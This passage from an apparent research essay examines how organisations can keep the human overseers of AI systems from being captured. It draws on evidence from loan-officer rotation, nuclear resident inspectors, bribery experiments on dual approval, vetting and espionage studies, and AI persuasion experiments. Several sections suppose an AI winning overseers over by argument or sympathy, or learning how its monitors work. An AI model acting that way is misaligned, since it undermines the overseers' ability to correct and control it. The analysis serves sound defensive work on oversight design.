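Another explanation is that the newcomers didn't know the farmers and so collected the loans badly. To test this, Bhowal and colleagues looked at loans that the same officer handled from beginning to end because a planned move was delayed. These loans also did worse than loans made earlier, by about 15 percentage points in the stricter test. This suggests that officers who expected to leave selected loans carelessly. The evidence that their successors also neglected the loans is weaker, as the researchers acknowledge.

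Rotation also had drawbacks for the farmers. Those whose loans had passed from one officer to another waited over a month longer for their next loan after repaying, presumably because the new officers distrusted the loans they had inherited.

In Argentina, rotation improved the officers' personal ratings, which included judgements about a firm's managers, but made no difference to the rating based on verifiable facts. The two banks therefore don't show simply that rotation works for hard information and fails for soft. Documents and monthly reports may have mattered because they let a successor show that a judgement had been wrong. An officer in Argentina also lost business when a successor exposed her, whereas exposure may have done an officer much less harm in India, where promotion depended mostly on years of service. The loans had different terms, and one study measured reporting while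 the other measured repayment. With only two banks, nobody can tell how much each difference contributed to the results.

An overseer's decisions about an AI draw on both hard and soft information. The system's logs are hard information if someone else keeps them. A belief that the system "usually means well" is soft, and a successor can't check how it was formed. The Indian results suggest that in the last weeks of a posting, an overseer may approve access whose consequences will appear only after she has left. The company could make such approvals expire on the day she leaves, so her successor has to decide again. It could also have her write down what she expects the system to do with the access, so her successor can compare that with the logs.

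### Inspectors who live near the plant

Some overseers work every day inside the organisation they check, much like the evaluators AI companies have begun to let in. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations resident inspectors at nuclear plants, and they usually live nearby. The NRC's *Resident Inspector Program* (2022) describes a policy that discouraged inspectors from socialising with plant employees, required them to disclose any earlier relationships with those employees, and barred them from staying at one plant for more than seven years.

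In September 2025 the commissioners raised the limit on inspectors' postings from seven years to ten because they were having trouble filling the posts, according to the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2025). That June, Hanson, a commissioner who left the agency before the decision, had written that inspectors have to live in the communities around their plants, so the old limit made them move at least every seven years (*Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042*, 2025). The commissioners ordered a later assessment of how the change affects recruitment and retention, but not of whether inspectors become more lenient between their seventh and tenth years.

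In a 1997 paper, the NRC reported that its resident inspectors had less experience on average than in the past, and that attrition had risen in each of the previous four years. The commissioners had asked how to balance objectivity against continuity of expertise. A short limit on time in a post can defeat its purpose if it drives out the experienced people who would have rotated into each other's posts.

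The NRC's *Fuel Cycle Resident Inspection Program* (2026), which covers resident inspectors at certain nuclear fuel facilities, now sets a ten-year limit too. A promotion doesn't restart the ten years, and an inspector should not normally return to the same facility, even after working elsewhere. The agency also uses measures that cost less than moving a family. Every inspector must spend at least one week a year inspecting another site, "to enhance objectivity", and must vary night and weekend visits so that the operator can't predict them.

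A new inspector at these facilities typically overlaps with the old one for about three months. This preserves knowledge that rotation would otherwise lose, but it also gives the outgoing inspector time to pass on a favourable opinion of the operator. A newcomer might do better to examine the records alone before hearing the predecessor's opinion. The Leung case, in which supervisors kept changing while Smith stayed, shows how easily a newcomer can adopt the view of the person who knows most.

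None of this shows that the limits keep inspectors independent. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) investigated inconsistent guidance on inspectors' postings and objectivity. In its self-assessment for 2025, the NRC rated its measure of "Resident Inspector Objectivity through Diverse Experience" red and attributed the rating to that year's government shutdown. Judging by its name, the measure uses varied experience as a proxy for objectivity, but an inspector with varied experience could still be lenient with a familiar plant.

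The longer limit lets the agency test whether familiarity leads resident inspectors to report fewer problems. It could compare residents' reports from their eighth, ninth and tenth years with their earlier ones, using the findings of visiting inspectors at the same plants as a benchmark, much as Hertzberg and colleagues used the other banks' ratings. If residents reported fewer problems over time while visitors did not, familiarity would be a likely cause.

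Bank supervisors must also decide whether to rotate examiners who work inside one large bank. Anthropic compared its six METR evaluators to such examiners. An examiner who called a bank sound last year has a reason to defend that judgement, as the Argentine loan officers did, so a successor should be freer to disagree. Examiners' mistakes are harder to detect than loan officers', because large banks seldom fail, while loans fail often enough for a bank to learn which officers' ratings were wrong. A lenient examiner can therefore look as good as a careful one for many years. So can a lenient overseer of an AI that has never tried anything serious, and a successor who finds nothing can't show whether the predecessor was right or lucky.

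### More people, less time with each

The players in Abbink's game did not know who their partners were and never spoke to them. The two bank studies measured ratings and defaults, but not whether officers had grown fond of their borrowers. So these studies provide evidence on deals that depend on future rewards and bad news that someone has a reason to hide. They did not test whether rotation protects an overseer who comes to care about an AI or is convinced by its sincere argument.

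Rotation might even make it more likely that the system wins someone over by argument, because it exposes more people to the system. Suppose that a new overseer has a 5 percent chance of being won over by argument in the first few weeks, and almost none after that. One person who stays for five years gives the system one such opportunity. Ten people who stay for six months each give it ten, and the chance that at least one of them is won over is about 40 percent. If the danger instead comes from an attachment that takes a year to form, six-month postings would prevent nearly all such attachments.

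If the risk were the same in every month of contact, rotation would hardly change the total risk. A company setting a limit would therefore need to know whether the risk rises or falls as an overseer spends more time with a system, and none of these studies measured that. The AI box game suggests that arguments can persuade some people within hours, while the affair between Smith and Leung began several months after they met. These are anecdotes and don't show how common such outcomes are. The 40 percent figure also applies only if any one of the ten overseers could grant the system's request alone.

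## Experiments on requiring a second person

If two overseers must both approve an AI's request, winning over one of them is not enough. Suppose each has a 5 percent chance, or one in 20, of being won over. If the two chances are independent, the chance that both are won over is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or one in 400, so requiring a second approval seems to make the organisation 20 times safer. This is the simple case for dual handling, and the two-agent rule that the FBI waived for Smith relied on the same idea.

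### When one capture makes another more likely

The calculation assumes that the capture of one overseer tells us nothing about the other. If each has the same chance *p* of being captured, and ρ is the correlation between them, the chance that both are captured is

p² + ρp(1 − p).

With a correlation of 0.3, this comes to 0.0025 + 0.3 × 0.0475 = 0.01675, almost seven times the earlier figure. If the first overseer is captured, the second now has about a one-in-three chance of being captured too. The second signature still removes two thirds of the risk, so it is worth having, but it is far from a twentyfold improvement. (The 0.3 is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the correlation among people who oversee an AI.)

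Shared work can create such a correlation, because two researchers on one project both need the model to do well. Friendship can too, since people dislike challenging a friend's judgement. The same persuader may also reach both people, as Leung did with Smith and Cleveland. An AI that talks to both overseers can find what works on the first and try it on the second.

As with rotation, involving more people also gives the system more chances to win someone over. This matters for anything one overseer can do alone, such as revealing a password or telling the system how its monitors work, but not for a request that needs both signatures.

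### Schikora's pairs of officials

Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, found that a second person can make things worse. The formula doesn't allow for this, because even with perfect correlation it puts the chance that both overseers are captured at 5 percent, the same as for one overseer.

His 192 participants in Munich played a game similar to Abbink's. In each round a briber had 12 units of money and could offer any part of it to an official, who received three times the amount offered. An official who accepted could either keep the bribe and do nothing or deliver a favour. The favour cost her 4 units, gave the briber 16 and took 24 from other participants in some sessions and from a donation to Doctors without Borders in others. The same people stayed together for ten rounds.

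Some bribers faced one official and others faced two, who had to agree. The two voted separately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's votes and voted again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange text messages for a minute. If that didn't settle it, the honest choice took effect, so either official could block a corrupt deal.

Lone officials completed a corrupt deal in 25 percent of cases. Pairs did so in 47 percent of cases when each official received the full bribe, and in 42 percent when they had to split it. If each member of a pair had been as willing as a lone official, the rate would have been about 6 percent if they decided independently and 25 percent if they always made the same choice. Correlation between partners' choices therefore can't explain the result by itself, and being in a pair must have changed what people were willing to do.

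This happened partly because officials who first voted no often changed their vote. About half of all the pairs' corrupt deals began with such a disagreement. When each official received the full bribe, both voted to deliver the favour at the first attempt in 24 percent of cases, almost exactly the rate for lone officials. They disagreed at first in another 32 percent, and 73 percent of those disagreements ended in a corrupt deal, even though the objector had a veto. When the officials split the bribe, 53 percent of disagreements ended that way.

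Schikora also sorted the 132 statements that officials sent each other. In more than half, officials argued for a strategy that would earn more money over the remaining rounds, with statements such as "Let us cooperate, otherwise we won't get any profit". They mentioned the harm to other people in only 12 percent. When someone raised it, an argument for profit usually followed in the same chat, and most of those conversations ended in a corrupt deal.

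Some lone officials may also have looked more honest than they were, because an official who kept the bribe and cheated the briber counted as not having completed a corrupt deal. Pairs were more inclined to hold out for a good offer, but they were more reliable once they got one and better at keeping a profitable relationship going. By Schikora's estimates, a bribe of 2 units succeeded 15 percent of the time with a lone official and 9 percent with a pair who each received the full bribe. For a bribe of 9 units, the figures were 64 and 89 percent.

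The participants were students playing for small sums, in only 28 pairs, with no employer and no punishment. Both officials also profited from every successful bribe, so they were much more like two members of a product team who would both benefit if a model got wider access than like an approver from outside the team.

If the first vote had been final, the pairs would have been about as corrupt as lone officials, assuming the rule didn't change how they voted. An organisation could therefore collect the two decisions separately and treat any refusal as final, because a veto loses most of its protective value if overseers can discuss a refusal until it is withdrawn.

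### What happens when the two can talk

In *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment*, Bühren, Li and colleagues (2015) also found more corruption in groups than among individuals, in both China and Germany. This was true of both the people offering bribes and those taking them. The exception was German women, who were less corrupt in groups than alone.

Other experiments support requiring a second person. In *Do two bribe less than one?*, Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019) required two people to agree before they could offer a bribe. This made no difference when the game was played once, but it reduced bribes when the game was repeated. The second person was on the briber's side, so the result may not apply to the people a briber is trying to win over.

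Imke Horten, a student at the University of Passau, noticed that the groups that had become more corrupt could talk among themselves, while the pairs in Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch's experiment could not. For the seminar paper *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle* (2018), Horten had pairs of officials decide whether to accept a bribe, and let some pairs chat for 30 seconds first.

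Without the chat, officials accepted half of the bribes they were offered, and both members of a pair accepted 25 percent of the time, as expected if they decided independently. With the chat, individual acceptance was only slightly higher, at 52 percent, but both accepted 41 percent of the time. By the formula above, half a minute of conversation raised the correlation from zero to almost 0.6. The pairs also agreed more often to refuse, and most of their messages were attempts to settle on the same answer.

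This is weak evidence because Horten rewarded her 177 participants with snacks, recruited many of them on the spot, and had no lone officials for comparison. But her result shows how two people can lose their independence without either becoming more corruptible. Although a company can't stop colleagues from talking, it can ask each of them for a decision before they discuss the request.

*How Do Intermediaries Affect the Effectiveness of the Four-Eyes-Principle?* (Fan, Ying and colleagues, 2019) found that requiring two officials reduced corruption by making it harder to know what bribe would work. The benefit disappeared when an intermediary knew the lowest bribe an official would take. An AI that works with both overseers every day may learn without an intermediary what each of them cares about and would refuse. It would know much less about an approver who never talks to it.

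### Pairs who lie together

Two people can also lead each other into dishonesty when, unlike in these bribery games, no outsider is trying to corrupt them. In *The collaborative roots of corruption*, Weisel and Shalvi (2015) had one person roll a die in private and report the number to a partner, who then rolled a die and reported too. If the two numbers matched, each player earned that number in euros; otherwise they earned nothing. Honest pairs should match about 16.7 percent of the time. Over 20 rounds, the pairs reported a match 81.5 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for people who played both roles alone.

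The players also seem to have influenced each other. In five of the 20 pairs, the first player reported a six every time, and all five of their partners reported a match every time. Only five of the other 15 second players reported a match every time. These numbers are small, but a British version of the experiment found a similar pattern. *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment* notes that another replication, by Wouda and colleagues, found a similar but smaller effect.

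Weisel and Shalvi then paid the second player a flat €1 per round, whatever the dice showed. Matches fell from 16.3 to 8.3 out of 20. They fell by a similar amount when the *first* player's pay was fixed instead, although the second player still stood to gain as much as before. People apparently lied more readily when both would profit. But 8.3 was still well above the 3.3 expected from honest players, so some people lied to benefit a partner when they had nothing to gain themselves. An overseer with no stake in a model's success might likewise sign off as a favour to a colleague who has a stake in it.

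The effect of shared profit is less certain than this experiment suggests. *Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) combined 87,771 decisions by 10,923 people and found no overall difference between groups whose members gained equally from lying and groups whose members gained unequally. But the unequal groups include cases where one person only earned more than another, which is a much smaller change than removing someone's stake. The review therefore doesn't rule out that an approver without a stake is better than one with a stake.

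Leib and colleagues did find that people lied more when their partners lied and as a task went on. Groups that talked and gave one joint answer lied more than groups whose members answered separately, which fits Horten's result. People lied less when it hurt a third party. This effect may not help much with an AI, because the people a bad approval would hurt are usually distant and the harm is uncertain.

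Like Smith, an overseer who has signed something improper can't report a partner without confessing too. In *Scientific American*, Leib suggests that organisations should forgive people for their own part in wrongdoing if they come forward.

Partners in these games could trust each other because neither could gain by cheating the other, as real accomplices often can. Andrighetto, Angelovski and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and trustworthiness in the villain's dilemma*, gave the second player a way to double-cross the first. If both reported a six, each earned 6, but if the second player reported a five instead, the second player earned 11 and the first got nothing. The 378 students played in groups of six, where they could choose partners over 30 rounds.

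When everyone could see what everyone else had reported in the previous round, both players in a pair reported a six in 39 percent of interactions. When players saw only their current partner's previous report, the figure was about 9 to 12 percent. Players colluded much more when they had more information about one another. Long-standing colleagues know a lot about one another, so a second approver might be a better safeguard if the company picked one at random for each request.

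Yet the need for an accomplice does not always deter people. *Easier Together* (Verbel, 2024) found that people were more willing to take part in bribery, which needs two people, than to embezzle money alone, even though the outcomes were the same. Andrighetto and colleagues cite two surveys of real fraud in which the share of cases or offenders involving collusion was 51 percent and 62 percent. The surveys cover only detected fraud, so they omit schemes that people abandoned because they would have needed a partner.

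### A monitor who only reports

The second person can monitor a decision without sharing in it. *The behavioural foundations of international anti-bribery laws*, by Alysandratos, Barr and colleagues, reports an online experiment run between 2020 and 2022 with 2,506 people in nine countries. An investor could bribe a public servant at the expense of a third player. In some games, a monitor who could not approve or block anything and received none of the bribe could then pay 5 points to report the investor. A report had a 50 percent chance of succeeding, and a successful one cost the investor 20 points.

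The monitor's presence cut the share of investors who offered a bribe by about 10 percentage points, even though reporting brought her only a loss. A purely selfish monitor would never report, so investors should have ignored her. An investor who offers 5 points would raise his earnings from 35 to 45 if the public servant accepts. If he is sure the monitor will report him, he expects to lose 10 points to the fine, which cancels the gain.

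Investors' beliefs about the monitor seem to have mattered most. Those who expected her to report were about 20 percentage points less likely to offer a bribe, and once the researchers controlled for this belief, her presence had no further effect. But the researchers did not assign beliefs at random, and honest investors may expect others to be honest too. The beliefs were also inaccurate. Investors expected German monitors to report most often, but American monitors reported at least as often.

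Being a monitor also appears to have changed how people saw bribery. Participants randomly assigned to be monitors later rated offering and taking bribes as less acceptable than investors did. In Schikora's game, by contrast, the second official received a share of the profits. A second overseer may take looking for problems seriously if the company gives her that job, but she may come to see refusals as a nuisance if it asks her to help get requests approved.

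Monitors were still not impartial. They were 5 to 7 points less likely to report an investor from their own country, although the two never met or spoke. A monitor who has lunch with an overseer every day might be considerably more lenient. The investor also couldn't offer the monitor anything, so the experiment did not test what happens when the person she is watching tries to win her over as well.

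### Tirole's theory of the bribed supervisor

The economist Jean Tirole analysed that problem in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986). His model has an owner, a worker and a supervisor. The owner sees what the worker produces but cannot tell whether a good result came from hard work or easy conditions. The supervisor sometimes gets proof that conditions were easy. That proof would let the owner pay the worker less, so the worker has a reason to pay the supervisor to hide it.

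The owner can prevent this by rewarding the supervisor for producing the proof. If hiding it is worth $100 to the worker, he will pay the supervisor up to $100 to do so, and the owner must offer her at least that much. This makes honest supervision more expensive, so the owner may prefer to give the worker less to gain from hiding it, for example by making his pay depend less on results. In the model, the supervisor can conceal evidence but not invent it. If she could invent it, the reward would encourage false accusations.

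Overseers of an AI could be paid for reporting problems in the same way, as long as someone else can check the evidence in the logs. But the theory assumes that loyalty can be bought. That fits overseers who are captured through personal gain, and a bonus could also offset part of what an overseer loses when a successful project stalls. The theory is much less useful for an overseer who believes the AI is suffering, because no bonus the company offers is likely to seem worth betraying the AI for.

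A company can also make evidence harder to hide by automatically sending logs to three reviewers who don't know one another. A captured overseer would then have to win over all three.

### Two keys for a nuclear weapon

Physical versions of dual control are old. *Trust and trustworthiness in the villain's dilemma* mentions padlocks with two separate keys, reportedly developed in Soviet Russia to reduce theft. The best-known modern example is the US military's two-person rule for nuclear weapons, under which nobody may be alone with a weapon or its critical controls. Both people must have passed a reliability screening and know the work well enough to recognise an incorrect or unauthorised step.

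In a control centre for land-based missiles, two officers must turn their launch switches at the same time, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. This arrangement is stricter than requiring a second signature, which a colleague can add the next day without reading the request. The rule for nuclear weapons requires the second person to be present, understand the task and take part in it.

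There is little public evidence that the rule works. No unauthorised American launch is publicly known, but the weapons also have coded locks and armed guards, and few officers may ever have wanted to launch one. There is no public count of unauthorised acts that a second person stopped, and no comparison with similar weapons controlled by one person.

Two incidents show that people in this system can fail together, although neither defeated the two-switch mechanism. In August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed missiles onto a bomber, which flew them to Louisiana. Several people in turn should have noticed the warheads, but none did. Missile officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana were supposed to be reliable checks on one another, but in 2014 the Air Force found that dozens of them had cheated on proficiency tests or had known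 about the cheating and said nothing.

The launch procedure normally also requires a second crew, in a different control centre, to turn its switches before the missiles will launch. If two officers talked each other into launching during a long shift underground, they would still need the agreement of two people who had not been in the room. An AI company could likewise require a second approval from another team, but if both teams used the same model, both would still be exposed to its influence.

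## What vetting can and cannot detect

A second approver helps only if at least one of the two people is still loyal, and rotation helps only if the successor is. Organisations therefore try to choose trustworthy people in the first place. Before a government lets someone handle secrets, investigators confirm the person's identity, search criminal and financial records, and interview the applicant and people who know them. Some agencies also use a polygraph, which records heart rate and other physical responses while the person answers questions. Many agencies repeat the checks every few years. The US government has been introducing continuous vetting, in which automated searches flag an arrest or a new debt soon after it appears.

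Paul Martin, who once ran the British agency that advised on protecting national infrastructure, sorts such measures by when they apply. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) calls the checks made before someone gets access *pre-trust* measures. *In-trust* measures continue while the person has access, and include monitoring how staff use computers, giving colleagues a confidential way to raise concerns, and looking after employees who are in difficulty. Both depend on *foundations* such as governance and workplace culture. The FBI's five-year limit on handlers was an in-trust measure with poor foundations, because the bureau kept no reliable list of the agents who had asked to stay.

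Martin and Mercer wrote about AI systems that betray an organisation from within, but their model comes from work on human employees and fits overseers more directly. They also warn that many personnel security practices have only limited evidence behind them.

Some people use "vetting" for all these measures and others only for the checks before employment, according to a summary of Martin's textbook published by CREST, a British research centre on security threats. A single check can examine only what has already happened. *An outsider's perspective on insider risk* reports that in January 2024, after a serving officer had murdered Sarah Everard, the UK police screened more than 307,000 of their own personnel. This kind of screening may find people with a troubling past, but it cannot identify someone whose misconduct will begin next year. Martin cautioned that screening alone would not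 solve the problem.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

Even when disloyalty already exists, it is hard to find because it is rare. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a scientific review of polygraph screening at the US Energy Department's laboratories, illustrates this with an imaginary workforce of 10,000 people, ten of them spies. It assumes a test with an accuracy index of 0.90, which means that if one spy and one loyal employee took it, the spy would look more deceptive nine times out of ten. Examiners still have to decide how suspicious a result must be before someone fails.

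| | Strict threshold | Lenient threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Loyal employees who fail for each spy caught | about 200 | about 20 |

The strict threshold wrongly fails 16 percent of loyal employees. Because there are 999 loyal employees for every spy, most of the people it flags are loyal. To catch the same eight spies with only one false alarm for each, the test would have to fail 0.08 percent of loyal employees, 1/200 of the assumed rate.

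With the lenient threshold, far fewer people come under suspicion, but passing the test barely lowers the chance that a given employee is a spy, from one in 1,000 to about one in 1,245.

Real polygraph screening is probably less accurate than this. The National Research Council relied on 57 studies, all of which asked about specific incidents, typically mock crimes. Screening has to use vaguer questions, such as whether someone has ever revealed classified information to an unauthorised person. A determined spy may also learn to control the responses the machine records. The council concluded that the test was not accurate enough to justify relying on it for screening federal employees. The Energy Department's programme later shrank from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

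Polygraphs may still deter people or prompt them to confess. But the National Research Council found no evidence that people confess more readily when tested with a real polygraph than with an inert machine they believe is one. It was more concerned that officials would trust the test too much and relax other precautions. The FBI was similarly reassured by the old tests that Leung had passed.

In the United States, the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from screening staff by polygraph, so an AI company usually could not do it. The test would also suit the problem poorly, because it is meant to detect lying, and an overseer who has been won over without realising it can honestly say that she is loyal.

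The same arithmetic applies to any other check, including software that flags overseers who seem too close to a model. Suppose a company has 200 overseers, two of whom have been captured, and its software is as accurate as the strict test above. The software would flag about 32 loyal overseers and one or two captured ones. That is still about 20 false alarms for each correct one, but the company could investigate all 33 or 34 people.

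The National Research Council noted that doctors can use an imperfect screening test when they have a more accurate one to follow it, and that the polygraph has no such follow-up. When vetting flags an overseer, an AI company could create a follow-up test by asking a colleague who has never worked with the system to repeat a sample of the overseer's decisions, so a false alarm would not have to harm anyone's career.

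### When Americans who spied began

The fullest public data on when employees become spies come from PERSEREC, a US Defense Department research centre. Its report *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) covers 209 people. When they began spying, 138 held a security clearance and 62 did not; the status of the other nine is unknown.

Of the 62, 21 worked with someone who had current access. Herbig puts Leung in this group. Another 12 used secrets they remembered or had kept from an earlier job. So at least 150 of the 209 had been trusted with secrets at some point. Like those 12, an overseer who leaves an AI company still knows how its monitoring works.

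These figures don't show that vetting is useless, because they cover only trusted employees who spied, not the people vetting kept out. They also don't show that investigators missed something in the initial vetting. *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002) examined 150 cases and found that very few people had sought access in order to spy. *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019), which studied 83 people convicted of taking Defense Department material, also describes employees who changed after they joined. Both studies come from PERSEREC and cover some of the same period, so they are not fully independent, but Martin and Mercer also say that most known insiders turned after joining.

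The exceptions did a lot of damage. Vetting before employment is meant to catch people recruited before they apply, but it missed Ana Montes and Kendall Myers. Marta Velazquez, an agent for Cuba, recruited Montes, a fellow student, in the 1980s. The two travelled secretly to Cuba for training, which included practice polygraph tests. Montes became the top analyst on Cuba at the Defense Intelligence Agency and spied for 17 years. Cuban intelligence also recruited Myers and told him to look for a job with access to secrets, which he found at the State Department.

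Many of the 209 were under strain before they began. A third had debt problems. About 10 percent had started an affair, 10 percent had marital problems and 9 percent had separated or divorced, with some people in more than one group. In their earlier study, Herbig and Wiskoff found that a quarter had been through a personal crisis in the preceding months.

These figures are not a reliable list of causes. They come mostly from press reports and other public accounts written after the spying came to light, and much of the information is missing. Like the lists of corrupted prison officers, they also leave out loyal colleagues.

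Money was also a motive less often than the debt figures suggest. Among the 67 people who began spying in 1990 or later, 28 percent were motivated at least partly by money, and 68 percent received no payment. A quarter of this group were caught before they passed anything on, which partly explains the lack of payment. A financial check would therefore miss many such people.

Benjamin Bishop is one of the people vetting might have missed. In 2011 he was 59, a retired army officer with one of the highest clearances, working as a contractor at a military headquarters in Hawaii while his wife and daughter stayed in Utah. At a conference he met a 27-year-old Chinese graduate student, and they became lovers. She asked for help with her research, and he eventually gave her classified information about nuclear war plans and missile defence. Prosecutors did not charge her, so it is unclear whether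 she set out to recruit him.

Investigators could not have found this relationship when they first cleared Bishop, because it did not exist yet. The rules required him to declare his foreign contacts, and he declared her, but under a masculine form of her name. Like Smith, he controlled the information that was supposed to expose him. Herbig and Wiskoff found at least six people who were already spying when they were screened again and still kept their clearances.

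Most of the Americans who spied after 1990 volunteered, whereas an AI cultivating an overseer would make the first approach. This limits the comparison. Spies recruited by foreign intelligence services may be a better guide, and they were harder to stop. In the 2002 study, all but one of the recruits passed on information, while a quarter of all the spies were caught before they could.

### Watching for change

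If people change after they are hired, their employer may notice. Jaros and colleagues found that 65 of their 83 offenders (78 percent) had shown at least one warning behaviour before their arrest. Almost a quarter had told someone outside the scheme what they were doing. In 32 cases, other people had noticed worrying behaviour or a change in behaviour.

Warning signs that are common among spies can still be poor predictors of spying. Herbig and Wiskoff found behaviour of security concern in 80 percent of their cases, but said it could not predict espionage by itself. Suppose 10 percent of loyal employees behave similarly. In the imaginary workforce of 10,000, an employer would then have to investigate 999 loyal people to find eight spies.

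Jaros and colleagues compared the offenders' conduct with the official grounds for refusing a clearance. Foreign ties, dishonest conduct and mishandling of protected information were more common matches than problems with money, alcohol and drugs, which were among the least common. These results suggest that an AI company should pay more attention to how overseers handle requests and confidential information than to their finances. They seem to conflict with Herbig's finding about debt, but the two studies covered different people and used different definitions, and owing money is much more common than owing enough to lose a clearance.

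Colleagues are often the first to see such things but are reluctant to report them. Herbig describes a 1994 US poll in which respondents split evenly between reporting a security violation at once and first trying to talk the person out of it. In later focus groups, people said they would report conduct that was serious and clearly connected to security. PERSEREC used this finding to draw up a short list of specific acts, such as keeping classified material at home.

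An AI company could do the same. Staff would find it easier to report that a colleague had described the monitoring system to the model, or had continued a work conversation with it on a private account, than that the colleague seemed too fond of it. Asking for reports of fondness would also invite gossip. However, what people say in a focus group is only weak evidence of what they would do about a friend.

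Nuclear weapons programmes go further and monitor staff for changes as a condition of the job. Under the US military's Personnel Reliability Program, an official reviews a person's records, health and conduct before assigning them to nuclear duties, and the assessment continues throughout those duties. Supervisors, medical staff, colleagues and the person concerned are all expected to report anything that might affect the person's reliability, such as heavy drinking or serious family trouble. The Energy Department's equivalent, the Human Reliability Program, requires staff to be recertified every year.

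The official can suspend someone from nuclear duties without deciding whether they are loyal, and restore them when the problem has passed. Someone taking strong painkillers, for example, should not be guarding a warhead even if they are loyal. Since a removal doesn't imply disloyalty, the number of removals is a poor measure of how well the programme detects it. Nobody learns whether a removed person would have done any harm, so there is no way to count the false alarms.

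A programme like this works only if people speak up, and the missile officers at Malmstrom who knew about cheating on tests did not. People are likely to keep quiet, as Smith did, if a report could end a career. Martin recommends what CREST calls a welfare approach, in which the employer helps with whatever might be pushing someone towards harmful behaviour instead of punishing them at the first sign of trouble. An overseer going through a divorce could hand over her approval powers for a month while keeping her pay and other work. If she expected to lose her job, she would have good reason to hide the divorce, and perhaps to talk about it only with the model.

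### Screening for susceptibility to an AI

An AI company might try to hire people who would be hard for an AI to win over. It could ask applicants whether they are lonely, how much they trust chatbots and whether they think an AI can suffer. Each question corresponds to a plausible way of being won over, but the answers may not predict who would be. The National Research Council raised a similar objection to polygraph screening of job applicants, which uses evidence about one kind of past behaviour, such as drug use, to predict a different kind, such as betraying secrets. The council found no explicit theory connecting the two.

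To validate a test for overseers, researchers would have to give it to a large group, follow them for years and identify who had been captured. There is no agreed way to identify capture. Even for human insiders, Martin and Mercer report that narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others, are associated with only a slightly higher risk. There is no obvious reason these traits would make someone vulnerable to an AI. A person who cares little about others might be unlikely to help an AI out of sympathy but easy to win over with a promised reward.

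Suppose researchers did find a trait that doubled the risk. If 20 of every 100 applicants had it, 10 percent of them would eventually be captured, compared with 5 percent of the rest. If the company hired all 100, it would expect six captures, two among those with the trait and four among the others. If it replaced the 20 with people who lacked the trait, it would expect five. To prevent one capture, it would have rejected 18 people who would have stayed loyal.

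The trait might also be useful. Someone who worries about whether an AI can suffer may be more likely to report colleagues who mistreat one, and someone who enjoys long conversations with models may be better at finding their faults. Experiments that measure an AI's average effect on opinion would not help an employer decide which applicant to reject. A result from one model may not hold for the next, which may be better at adapting to the person it is talking to.

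Many applicants will have used the company's public models for years, so some may already be attached to one. Applicants could easily guess the right answers to a questionnaire. Their private chat histories would be harder to fake, but those can contain medical questions, confessions and other people's secrets. An employer that demanded them would learn far more than it needed, and would probably drive away good candidates who only wanted to protect their privacy.

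Vetting could also be unfair. Loneliness is more common after a bereavement or a move to a new country, so testing for it could exclude people for circumstances that will pass. Questions about emotional dependence can easily become questions about mental health, which US employers generally may not ask before making a job offer. The National Research Council cited evidence that, in polygraph tests, truthful members of stigmatised groups may show the same physical responses as people who are lying. A new test could have a similar bias, and the company might never find out because it would have so few confirmed captures to check the test against.

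It is fairer to ask every new overseer about things directly relevant to the job, such as a financial interest in the model's success or a close relationship with a companion chatbot built on it. The company could then assign anyone with such a tie to a different system instead of rejecting them.

### One check or continued attention

Checks before hiring are worthwhile because they can uncover existing facts that someone other than the applicant can confirm, such as a false identity or an undisclosed employer. They cost little compared with the harm another Montes could do. But an overseer's relationship with a particular AI mostly develops on the job, so even a perfect investigation before hiring would not address most of the risk. An AI company that can afford either deeper background checks or regular reviews of its overseers' decisions, but not both, should probably choose the reviews.

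PERSEREC's studies show that many spies turned after they had been trusted, and that colleagues sometimes noticed a change. But the studies don't compare workplaces that offered support with those that didn't, so they can't show how many cases earlier help would have prevented. An AI company could start collecting that evidence by recording every concern about an overseer, what it did in response, and whether an independent review of the overseer's decisions later found anything wrong.

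## Experiments on how strongly AI persuades people

The worked examples for rotation and dual handling used an assumed 5 percent chance that an AI would win over an overseer. Nobody has measured that chance, but researchers have measured how much a conversation with an AI changes people's opinions, usually about politics.

### How to read a persuasion experiment

Most of these experiments follow the same plan. Participants rate how strongly they agree with a statement. Researchers then randomly assign some of them to chat with an AI that argues for one side, and the rest to do something unrelated, such as chatting about a harmless topic. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again. Because the groups were assigned at random, they should be alike apart from the conversation, so the difference between their final ratings shows the conversation's effect. One person's change in rating would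 prove little, because people often answer the same question slightly differently the second time.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested whether an AI could persuade people that illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition fees that American state colleges charge local residents. Some participants chatted with an AI that argued for the policy, some watched a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds, and some watched an unrelated video. Compared with the unrelated video, the AI raised support by 20.3 percentage points and the campaign video by 13.5. If 40 out of 100 people supported the policy after the unrelated video, about 60 would support it after talking to the AI, and 53 or 54 after the campaign video. Of the 60 who agreed with the AI, about 40 would have supported the policy anyway, and the remaining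 40 people would still be opposed or undecided.

Other studies report how far people moved on average on a scale from 0 to 100. An effect of 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10 points, or that a fifth of people moved by 50 and the rest didn't move, so it doesn't mean that the AI converted 10 percent of them.

### More claims, and more false ones

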